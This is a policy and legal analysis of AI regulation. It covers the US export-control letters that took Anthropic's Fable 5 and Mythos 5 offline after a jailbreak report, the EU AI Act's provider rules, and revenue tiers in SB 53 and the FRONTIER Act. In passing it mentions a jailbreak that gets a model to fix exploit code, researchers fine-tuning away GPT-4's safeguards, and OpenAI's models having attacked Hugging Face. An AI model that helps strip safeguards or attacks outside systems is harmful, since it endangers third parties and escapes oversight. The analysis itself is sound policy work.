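The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. The proposal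 has no formula for combining the scores, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about a recall.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use a confidential "is-informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence for a particular kind of transaction, whereas exporters normally learn this from published rules and lists. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

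The letter to Anthropic specified three of the five parts of a scope test: the object (two named models), who decides (the Commerce Secretary) and the time (immediately, until further notice). It gave no property or cut-off that another developer could use to work out whether its own model might be named next.

According to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter demanded an "individually-validated license" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Such a licence makes sense for a shipment of chips to a known buyer. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have applied for one for each foreign user of a public chatbot, so in practice the requirement worked as a ban.

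Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an article on Mondaq (2026).

The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the same section requires and, if not, on what basis.

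The second ground comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. They let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person regardless of country. The requirement covered a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian officer. Commerce could answer that a restriction by country is easy to evade, because the officer can open an account under a Canadian name. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a hostile government might use.

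### Whether remote access is an export

Sending a machine abroad is an export. Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export". The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

A hosted model's user sends it text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the host's servers. It is uncertain whether the host has exported or released anything, but BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud computing mostly suggest that it hasn't.

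The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) decided that a company selling computing capacity over the internet ships no goods, software or technology to the customer, so the service is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The company therefore doesn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS added a limit that matters for AI: a provider still needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowing includes being aware that such assistance is highly probable.

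According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS confirmed in the second opinion, from 2011, that a foreign employee does not receive a deemed export of customers' data merely by maintaining a cloud company's servers. Giving that employee other controlled software or technology could still require a licence.

The third, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is the closest to a hosted model. It deals with foreign customers who send data to a program on an American server and get processed data back, without downloading the program. BIS found no export of software in this arrangement, but noted that "there may be export of technology in this context".

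Commerce's best argument starts from that last remark. Programs in 2014 mostly returned the customer's own data in another form, but a language model can return information the customer never had. The EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's answers, such as instructions that help someone build software for cyberattacks.

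Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without relying on individual answers or identifying any controlled item those answers would help to build. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and an answer the model hasn't yet written seems to be potential access at most.

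Commerce could also argue that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this. The journal compares distillation to reverse engineering. BIS's rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison helps Anthropic, but it is weaker if distillation recovers a large share of a model's abilities with less effort than reverse engineering takes to recover a program.

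The U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That wording could cover a foreign student in Boston using a model on servers in Texas, as well as an engineer in Toronto.

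Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still urging Congress to pass the bill on 25 June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The Biden administration's earlier AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, avoided the problem by extending export controls to model weights, which fit the law more easily because they are the technology itself. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, and BIS announced its rescission in May 2025. The rule would have done little against a jailbreak anyway, because controlling a hosted model's weights mainly restricts the developer's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that these staff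 may include some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards.

### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so how the government treated them suggests what it was trying to control.

| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 (fewer safeguards) | Fable 5 (more safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Trusted partners could use it | The public could use it |
| 12 to 26 June | Licence needed for any foreign person; offline | Licence needed for any foreign person; offline |
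| 26 to 30 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed for any foreign person; offline |
| After 30 June | No licence needed; Anthropic widens access in coordination with the government | No licence needed; back online on 1 July |

The middle step was a second letter, in which Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place for the listed organisations and said he could change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

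For four days, a Canadian engineer at a listed company needed a licence for the version with more safeguards but not for the version with fewer, even though both ran on the same weights. This made little sense if the weights were what mattered.

A dangerous ability is a somewhat better explanation. If officials were worried about everything the underlying model can do, they had reason to name both versions, since a bad enough jailbreak would make Fable equivalent to Mythos. A capability test on the model without safeguards would also put the two in the same class. But if officials were worried about the ability in Amazon's report, Anthropic's tests suggest that the government did not restrict many other models with the same ability. Rozenshtein mentions reports that officials had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

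The order in which the controls ended suggests that officials cared most about who had access to the capability. Mythos 5 returned first because only a short list of known organisations would use it. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so it could not return until its safeguards improved. On this view, the government was regulating a service, meaning a model together with its safeguards and users.

Commerce's letters identified the models that needed a licence by name, as the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model", which is a poor way to identify a service that changes. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5 a little further and sold it as "Fable 6", a lawyer could have argued that the letter didn't apply, although Commerce could have sent another the same day. The licence requirement would also have remained until Lutnick lifted it, even if Anthropic had added a much stronger filter under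 the same name.

A name can also cover more than one model. When a classifier blocks a request to the redeployed Fable 5, the service sends it to Opus 4.8, which the controls never covered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig therefore advised business customers, in the National Law Review (2026), to check the model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings in their own software. Without such a check, the owner of the tenants' website might not have known that its letters came from Fable 5.

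### The terms of the truce

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. His letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

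The original letter applied to two models, but the commitments also cover models that Anthropic has not built yet. The company has promised to give officials early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Other developers have made different arrangements. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter.

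No court has ruled on the controls. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the directive aside (NDTV, *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate statute on emergency economic powers protects from certain controls. Anthropic wasn't a party. Legion dropped its claims in early July, days after the government withdrew the directive (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court never decided whether remote access is an export.

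Naming one company's models also invites suspicion about the motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, which had put it on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Courts have since disagreed about the blacklisting. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a judge in California called it unlawful retaliation, while Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. Neither ruling concerns the export controls. A published standard that applied to every developer would have made the government's reasons for those controls easier to judge.

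In their letter of 18 June, the four House members asked Commerce twelve questions, including whether other public models had the ability that worried officials, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. One of the four, Ted Lieu, doesn't seem to object to the power itself. In August his website carried *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), written after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

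Mayer Brown suggests that, once BIS knows which technical features make a model worrying, it could use its existing rules to publish them in a temporary category of its control list. Every developer could then check its own models against them. BIS would have to choose a property and a cut-off, which it did not have to do in its letter to Anthropic.

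## Which company is covered

The Commerce Department easily decided whom to write to about Fable 5, because Anthropic had both trained the model and run the service. Other hosted services involve a developer, a company that retrained the model, a cloud firm that runs it and a website that sells it under another name. A rule has to apply to at least one of them. American lawmakers also consider a company's size, and some writers would make that the main test.

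### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the developer. Under the Act, another company may turn a model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act doesn't specify when that company becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission says in its 2025 guidelines that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

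For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is therefore 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Retraining with that much compute would cost about $17 million, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The owner of the tenants' website, who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand good letters, will use far less compute than that.

The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because training on the same extra text takes more compute with a large model than with a small one. A fixed number would therefore cover companies that modify large models first. With a fraction, a company that updates the whole model reaches the threshold when it uses about a third as much data as the original developer did, whatever the model's size.

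Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute was used to train the original. According to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines, providers must record their computational resources in the documentation they keep for the authorities, but the list of what they must give downstream companies doesn't include compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold for that class of model.

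| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | A third of that | Line if the figure is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| General-purpose, just above the criterion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The threshold is usually lower when the modifier doesn't know the figure. In the second row, it falls by a factor of 90, from about $4.2 million worth of computing to about $46,000. A modifier therefore has a good reason to ask for the figure, and a developer that keeps it secret makes its model riskier for others to retrain.

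The duties of a company that crosses the threshold depend on the original model. If that model was not in the systemic-risk class, the new provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. If the original was in that class, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

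The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". But modifications well below the threshold can be dangerous. A company that fine-tuned away a model's safeguards, as researchers did with GPT-4, would probably fall far below it. The company could still meet the underlying standard, a significant change in systemic risk, although in its published answers the Commission treats the one-third figure almost as the rule.

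As worded, the criterion also applies to each modification separately. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it received, and roughly double the total compute without any of them becoming a provider.

When a model is fine-tuned through an API, it can be unclear who modified it. The owner of the tenants' website picks the letters used for fine-tuning, but the weights stay on the host's machines. The Commission would decide this case by case, and says control over the weights may be an important factor, which suggests that the host would count as the modifier.

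The American definitions have no equivalent of the one-third rule. They add up the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. Suppose a start-up spends 10^22 operations fine-tuning an open-weight model that took someone else 2 × 10^26 to train. If the original run counts towards the start-up's total, the start-up has arguably trained a frontier model with about $14,000 of computing. If only its own computation counts, it is far below the threshold. The second reading fits the laws' purpose better, but the first is hard to rule out from the wording alone.

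### Hosts and resellers

Under Article 3(3) of the EU AI Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time, whether as a download, through an API or inside a chatbot. The table applies these definitions to common arrangements. The second row extends the Commission's reasoning to a case its guidelines don't list.

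| Arrangement | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A developer uploads its weights to another company's repository | The developer |
| A cloud firm serves open weights that the developer has already released in the EU | The developer |
| An application buys API access in the EU and resells it under its own brand | The company that developed the model |
| A company pays a contractor to build a model and sells it under its own name | The company that commissioned it |
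| Several organisations have a model built together | Usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself |
| A developer clearly bars use in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product sold there | The company selling the product |

The reseller in the third row may still be the provider of an AI *system* and have any duties the Act gives such providers. But it isn't answerable for the model just because it rebrands it, since it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The company in the fourth row is answerable even if it employs no engineers, because it had the model developed. The two cases can be hard to tell apart when a host heavily retrains an existing model for one customer, who then sells it as its own.

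In the last row, a sentence in the developer's licence can move the duties to someone else. The new provider must then document a training run it took no part in. The guidelines describe this outcome for a company that integrates the model into a system. A cloud firm that offers only API access to the barred model doesn't clearly fit that description. It doesn't fit Article 3(3) very well either, because it didn't develop the model.

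For open-weight models, the EU gives the duties to the developer, which has the least control over the hosted service. A cloud firm that hosts a copy of the model may be able to see what people ask it and switch it off, but the developer can't do either. The developer of a model in the systemic-risk class has to report serious incidents but may first hear of one in the news. If the model isn't in that class and has a genuinely free licence, its developer is exempt from most of the documentation, and the host has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models.

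In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud firms to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The firms would also have had to tell the department about transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The proposal applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, so it would have covered a company renting chips for a training run but probably not a person with a chatbot account. Its AI reporting requirement was based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

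That kind of rule uses the host as a source of information about customers, without making the host answerable for the model. This suits a company that bills its customers every month but may know little about what they are training.

### Revenue tiers

In the EU, a provider's duties for a systemic-risk model apply whatever the company's size. California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* incorrectly describes the law as applying only to companies above that threshold. New York's amended law uses the same revenue threshold.

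Companies already keep accounts of their revenue, so this test is easy to apply. But it counts revenue from all sales, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be in the heavier tier because of its grocery sales. A laboratory that had spent billions of dollars but not yet sold anything would be in the lighter tier.

### The FRONTIER Act

Federal legislators have tried to address this by adding a spending test. In June 2026, the congressional news outlet Roll Call described a federal draft with a single threshold of $500 million in gross revenue for the previous calendar year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, instead has two size tiers above a basic one. Every tier requires the company to have trained, or started to train, a foundation model that uses more than 10^26 operations. The duties below follow the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section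 Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
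| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

To enter a tier, a company and its affiliates must together meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. The company checks this on the first day of each month using figures from the previous three years, so one unusual quarter matters less than it would under a yearly test.

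Spending means money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. The definition isn't limited to frontier models, so a carmaker's work on self-driving counts too if the carmaker has also trained a frontier model. The definition doesn't list the cost of answering customers' requests, so more traffic to a hosted service raises the company's revenue under the test but doesn't by itself raise its spending.

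The bill would require large developers to submit details for a public registry. It would license the organisations that check very large developers, but it wouldn't require developers to obtain a licence. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model of a frontier developer of any size after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A final suspension order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding.

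A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The bill requires this official to set them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. If a company with $300 million in AI spending began to present such a risk, Congress would have to lower the threshold to cover it, because the official could not.

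Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it the same day to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

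Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Frank Pallone is in position to chair the energy and commerce committee from January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Voters gave AI policy unusual weight, but Lau, Frame and colleagues consider it unclear how the new majority will approach it (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

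### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has also pitched a federal bill to members of Congress, and Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) takes the size test from Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under that framework, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research and development costs. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports a spokesperson's statement that the draft represents the framework's proposals, so it probably uses the same figures.

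Eleven months before the framework, Anthropic had suggested applying a set of transparency duties to companies with $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending (PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*). The framework's revenue threshold is five times as high, perhaps partly because its duties are heavier.

The word "or" and the restriction to revenue from AI both strongly affect which companies are covered. Four invented companies illustrate this. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its yearly figures have stayed the same for three years.

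| Company | Total revenue a year | Revenue from AI a year | AI spending a year | SB 53's heavier tier? | FRONTIER Act tier | Within Anthropic's size test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | $4 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion | Yes | Very large | Yes |
| Laboratory with no product yet | $5 million | $5 million | $4 billion | No | Basic | Yes |
| Retail group | $60 billion | $100 million | $300 million | Yes | Basic | No |
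| Growing start-up | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million | No | Large | No |

The three tests agree only about the first company. The most troubling result is for the second, a laboratory that stays in the FRONTIER Act's basic tier because its revenue over three years is $15 million. With $4 billion a year to spend, it may well have one of the most capable models in the world. Replacing "and" with "or" in the bill would move the laboratory out of the basic tier, but on the bill's present figures it would also make the retail group a very large developer. Dropping the revenue condition but keeping the spending figures would put the laboratory in the top tier and leave the retail group where it is.

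### The case for regulating companies

In all these laws and proposals, a company's size matters only once it has trained a large enough model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that coverage should depend first on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no compute threshold, and they offer it as an illustration whose figures lawmakers could change.

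They argue that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A developer might guard a powerful new algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own one model that acts skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Together, the two could pose a risk that neither poses alone. A rule that applies only to models above a threshold would not cover the weaker one.

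Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banks. What a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory doesn't usually make that pill more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so US law regulates many financial firms themselves, with stricter rules for larger ones. A hosted AI service is more like a bank, because its safety depends on filters, monitoring and staff that the company can change at any time.

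This approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. If a duty applies to each new model, someone must decide whether extra training, a better tool or a looser filter turns Fable 5 into one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a large developer report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or runs. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whatever the company calls it. Avoiding disputes over what is new is probably the best reason to prefer their approach for hosted services, which change constantly under a fixed name.

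They add that a capability trigger gives a company a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A spending trigger doesn't, because the company's budget puts it in scope whatever its tests find.

The trigger still needs a definition of which research counts. The sample clause refers to models trained on extensive, diverse data with the aim of performing "a wide range of intellectual tasks", which reintroduces much of the difficulty of defining generality. A developer could try to classify its coding or robotics work as narrow research. That could help a company spending $1.1 billion avoid the trigger, but a company spending $5 billion would have to justify excluding most of its budget.

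Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which one large model brings the company into scope and the duties then extend to its other risky activities. They regard this as a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, because its risk framework must cover internal use, governance and the security of unpublished weights. But that framework applies to "each frontier model" of the developer, so it would still not cover the weaker model with the biological knowledge.

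### A small company with a dangerous model

A company of eight people could spend $2 million training an open-weight model to break into computer networks, and become very good at it. The company would fall below every revenue and spending threshold described above. Its retraining would probably use less than a third of the original compute, so the company would not meet the EU's criterion for modifiers either. It would be covered only under a test of capability, or if an official with the power to designate its model noticed it.

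Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. They write that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating large companies may no longer be enough, though it would still be necessary because the leading firms would still create risks. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of smaller firms had those abilities. They also suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining developers.

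How soon this becomes a serious gap depends on whether capability continues to follow spending. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that ever-larger training runs made regulation easier, because they needed so many chips and so much energy that officials could see which companies were doing them. If progress comes to depend less on huge training runs, large companies will no longer be the obvious place for officials to look. The dispute over Fable 5 is a minor warning, because even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration that had alarmed officials. But that ability was modest, so it is weak evidence of how fast the most dangerous abilities will spread.

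A spending test is a weak basis for deciding who may possess a dangerous model, but a better one for deciding whose internal practices officials should inspect. *Entity-Based Regulation* makes the point about inspection much more confidently than the point about possession. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and international rules and found that most regimes have settled on similar duties, such as publishing a safety plan and assessing risks, but still differ on what to govern.

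### Affiliates and partners

A company could try to stay under a size threshold by dividing itself, for example by splitting $2.4 billion of AI research spending equally among three sister firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Judges can disregard a corporate shell, labour law can treat linked firms as one enterprise, and banking rules add together companies under common control. Few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier, so it would be easy to notice if one of them tried this.

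The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates for this reason, but the federal bill's definition has a gap. It describes an affiliate as an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The drafters surely meant to include such subsidiaries, and adding "directly" would fix the text.

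Partnerships are harder because everyone involved may be acting in good faith. Suppose ten independent universities and companies each put $150 million into a shared model. None controls the others, so each has spent only $150 million, and there may be no single developer that counts as having spent the full $1.5 billion. The EU avoids this problem by treating the coordinator, or the consortium itself, as the provider. Spending is also hard to attribute when a cloud company with a minority stake in a laboratory supplies its chips for free. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", and the laboratory might not have incurred anything.

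### Advantage to the largest companies

Size tiers are partly a response to the common objection that AI regulation protects incumbents, who can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than newcomers can. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research spending would keep the burden on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a high enough threshold to reduce the pressure towards market concentration.

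The cost for a company just above the line is also smaller than the objection suggests. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, the three-year total would be $30 million, or 3% of the $1 billion minimum that a company must have spent on AI to be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. For a very large developer, it would be at most 0.3% of AI spending. The smaller company would bear a larger cost relative to its spending, but a company that has already found $1 billion for AI is unlikely to fail because of that difference. A company approaching the line might still hold back some spending, or delay a project until an expensive year drops out of the 36-month window.

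Incumbents may gain more from helping to write the rules than from the size thresholds. Anthropic's draft bill would regulate Anthropic, so its size test doesn't look self-serving. The complaints are about how the bill treats the companies it covers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that outside evaluators could certify themselves, that the Commerce Department would need a court order to stop a model, and that the bill would override state laws without letting the department set stronger standards later. He thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its safety concerns.

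CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the wording on state laws as "not precise enough".

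## Fixed definitions and case-by-case judgement compared

Legal theorists call a law with fixed definitions a rule and a law that officials apply case by case a standard. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds are a rule, so a company can use its own accounts to check whether it meets them on the first day of any month. OpenAI waited about ten months for officials to decide, under a standard, whether ChatGPT was a search engine.

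*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. Legislators settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or official works out what a standard required after they have acted. For example, an Act that applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations sets a rule, while one that applies to models that pose a serious risk to the public sets a standard.

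A definitional test is always a rule, because it fixes measurable attributes in advance. Functional tests can be rules or standards, and one law may contain both. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users is a rule, but its definition of a search engine needed a case-by-case decision once chatbots appeared. Capability tests can also be rules, such as "breaks into the test network in at least half of twenty attempts", or standards, such as "state-of-the-art capabilities".

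In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates this question of timing from a law's precision, or how finely it distinguishes between cases. When people compare a simple rule with a complex standard, as they often do, some of the standard's advantage in accuracy comes from its extra detail. California's SB 53 relies mainly on one number, while Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists several factors for officials to weigh. A legislature could also write a complex rule that covers, for instance, any model above 10^26 operations and any model above 10^24 with more than a million users. This would correct some of the errors that a single number produces without giving officials more discretion, but companies would have more to check.

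### Notice and cost

Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply, according to Kaplow. Suppose a government can spend €4 million on the studies behind a precise definition or €400,000 on those behind a vague one. Under the precise definition, each company spends €1,000 checking whether it is in scope. Under the vague one, each company spends €60,000 on lawyers and tests, and the authority spends €30,000 deciding its case. The precise definition saves €89,000 per company, so it recovers the extra €3.6 million spent on writing it once 41 companies have needed to check whether they are in scope.

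A fixed definition also helps the many companies that need to check whether they are covered and turn out not to be, so the small number training models near the frontier doesn't by itself favour a case-by-case standard. The owner of the tenants' website can work out for free that a compute test doesn't cover it, but might need a lawyer to apply a test of "serious risk". If the definition goes out of date and the government has to repeat its studies every two years, it needs 41 companies in each two-year period to justify the expense.

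A rule has an advantage over a standard only if companies can read it. The government can apply the hacking threshold under the US executive order of June 2026 as a rule, but because the threshold is classified, developers have to ask whether it applies to them, as they would under a standard.

Official guidance can clarify much of what a standard means before companies act. For example, the European Commission uses a criterion of 10^23 operations to interpret the phrase "significant generality" in the EU AI Act.

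### Error and official discretion

A rule's errors are predictable, so companies can exploit them. A developer that knows the threshold is 10^26 can stop at 9.9 × 10^25. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily work out how it applies to them, but a developer can use the same knowledge to stay just outside its scope.

Standards make that kind of planning harder, but they can lead companies to give up lawful services, as ByteDance and Alibaba probably did when they withdrew all their custom agents.

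An official who applies a standard can disregard a misleading number, but may also be badly informed or treat two similar companies differently. A rule reduces those risks once it is in force, though its number may itself be arbitrary. When only a few developers are near the threshold, legislators may know which of them a figure of 10^26 will include.

Procedure can limit an official's discretion. The European Commission must consider listed criteria before it designates a model, whereas the letter that took Fable 5 offline contained no criteria.

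### India's demand for permission

India's government briefly asked companies to seek permission for AI models under a very vague standard. On 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online intermediaries and platforms an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It asked them to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI models available to users on the Indian internet. The request took effect immediately, and companies had 15 days to report what they had done.

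The advisory defined neither "under-testing" nor "unreliable". Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, points out that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory that could show a model to be reliable. There was also no procedure for applying for permission. Even the most widely used models make mistakes, and the ministry itself told companies to warn users of the output's "possible and inherent fallibility". The advisory could therefore be read broadly, as requiring permission for every language model, or narrowly, so that a company could avoid seeking permission by declaring its tests finished.

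Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state responsible for information technology, tried to settle the advisory's scope on social media. On 4 March he wrote that it applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups, according to *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024). Indian law defines a "significant social media intermediary", which Tripathy describes as one with 5 million registered users in India, but it doesn't define a platform. In a second post that day, Chandrasekhar presented permission as a way for companies to protect themselves from liability. Sinha asks why, in that case, start-ups should be denied that protection.

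Within four days, the minister had narrowed the advisory's scope from all intermediaries to some large ones and begun describing the requirement as a kind of insurance, without changing the text. The advisory's legal basis was also doubtful. Sinha notes that it cited no power to demand prior approval and that advisories have no statutory force in India.

Shortly before the advisory, Chandrasekhar alleged that Google's Gemini had broken the law with its answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. The timing doesn't prove that this answer prompted the advisory, but the advisory had no criterion that would have stopped an official from refusing permission over a politically unwelcome answer.

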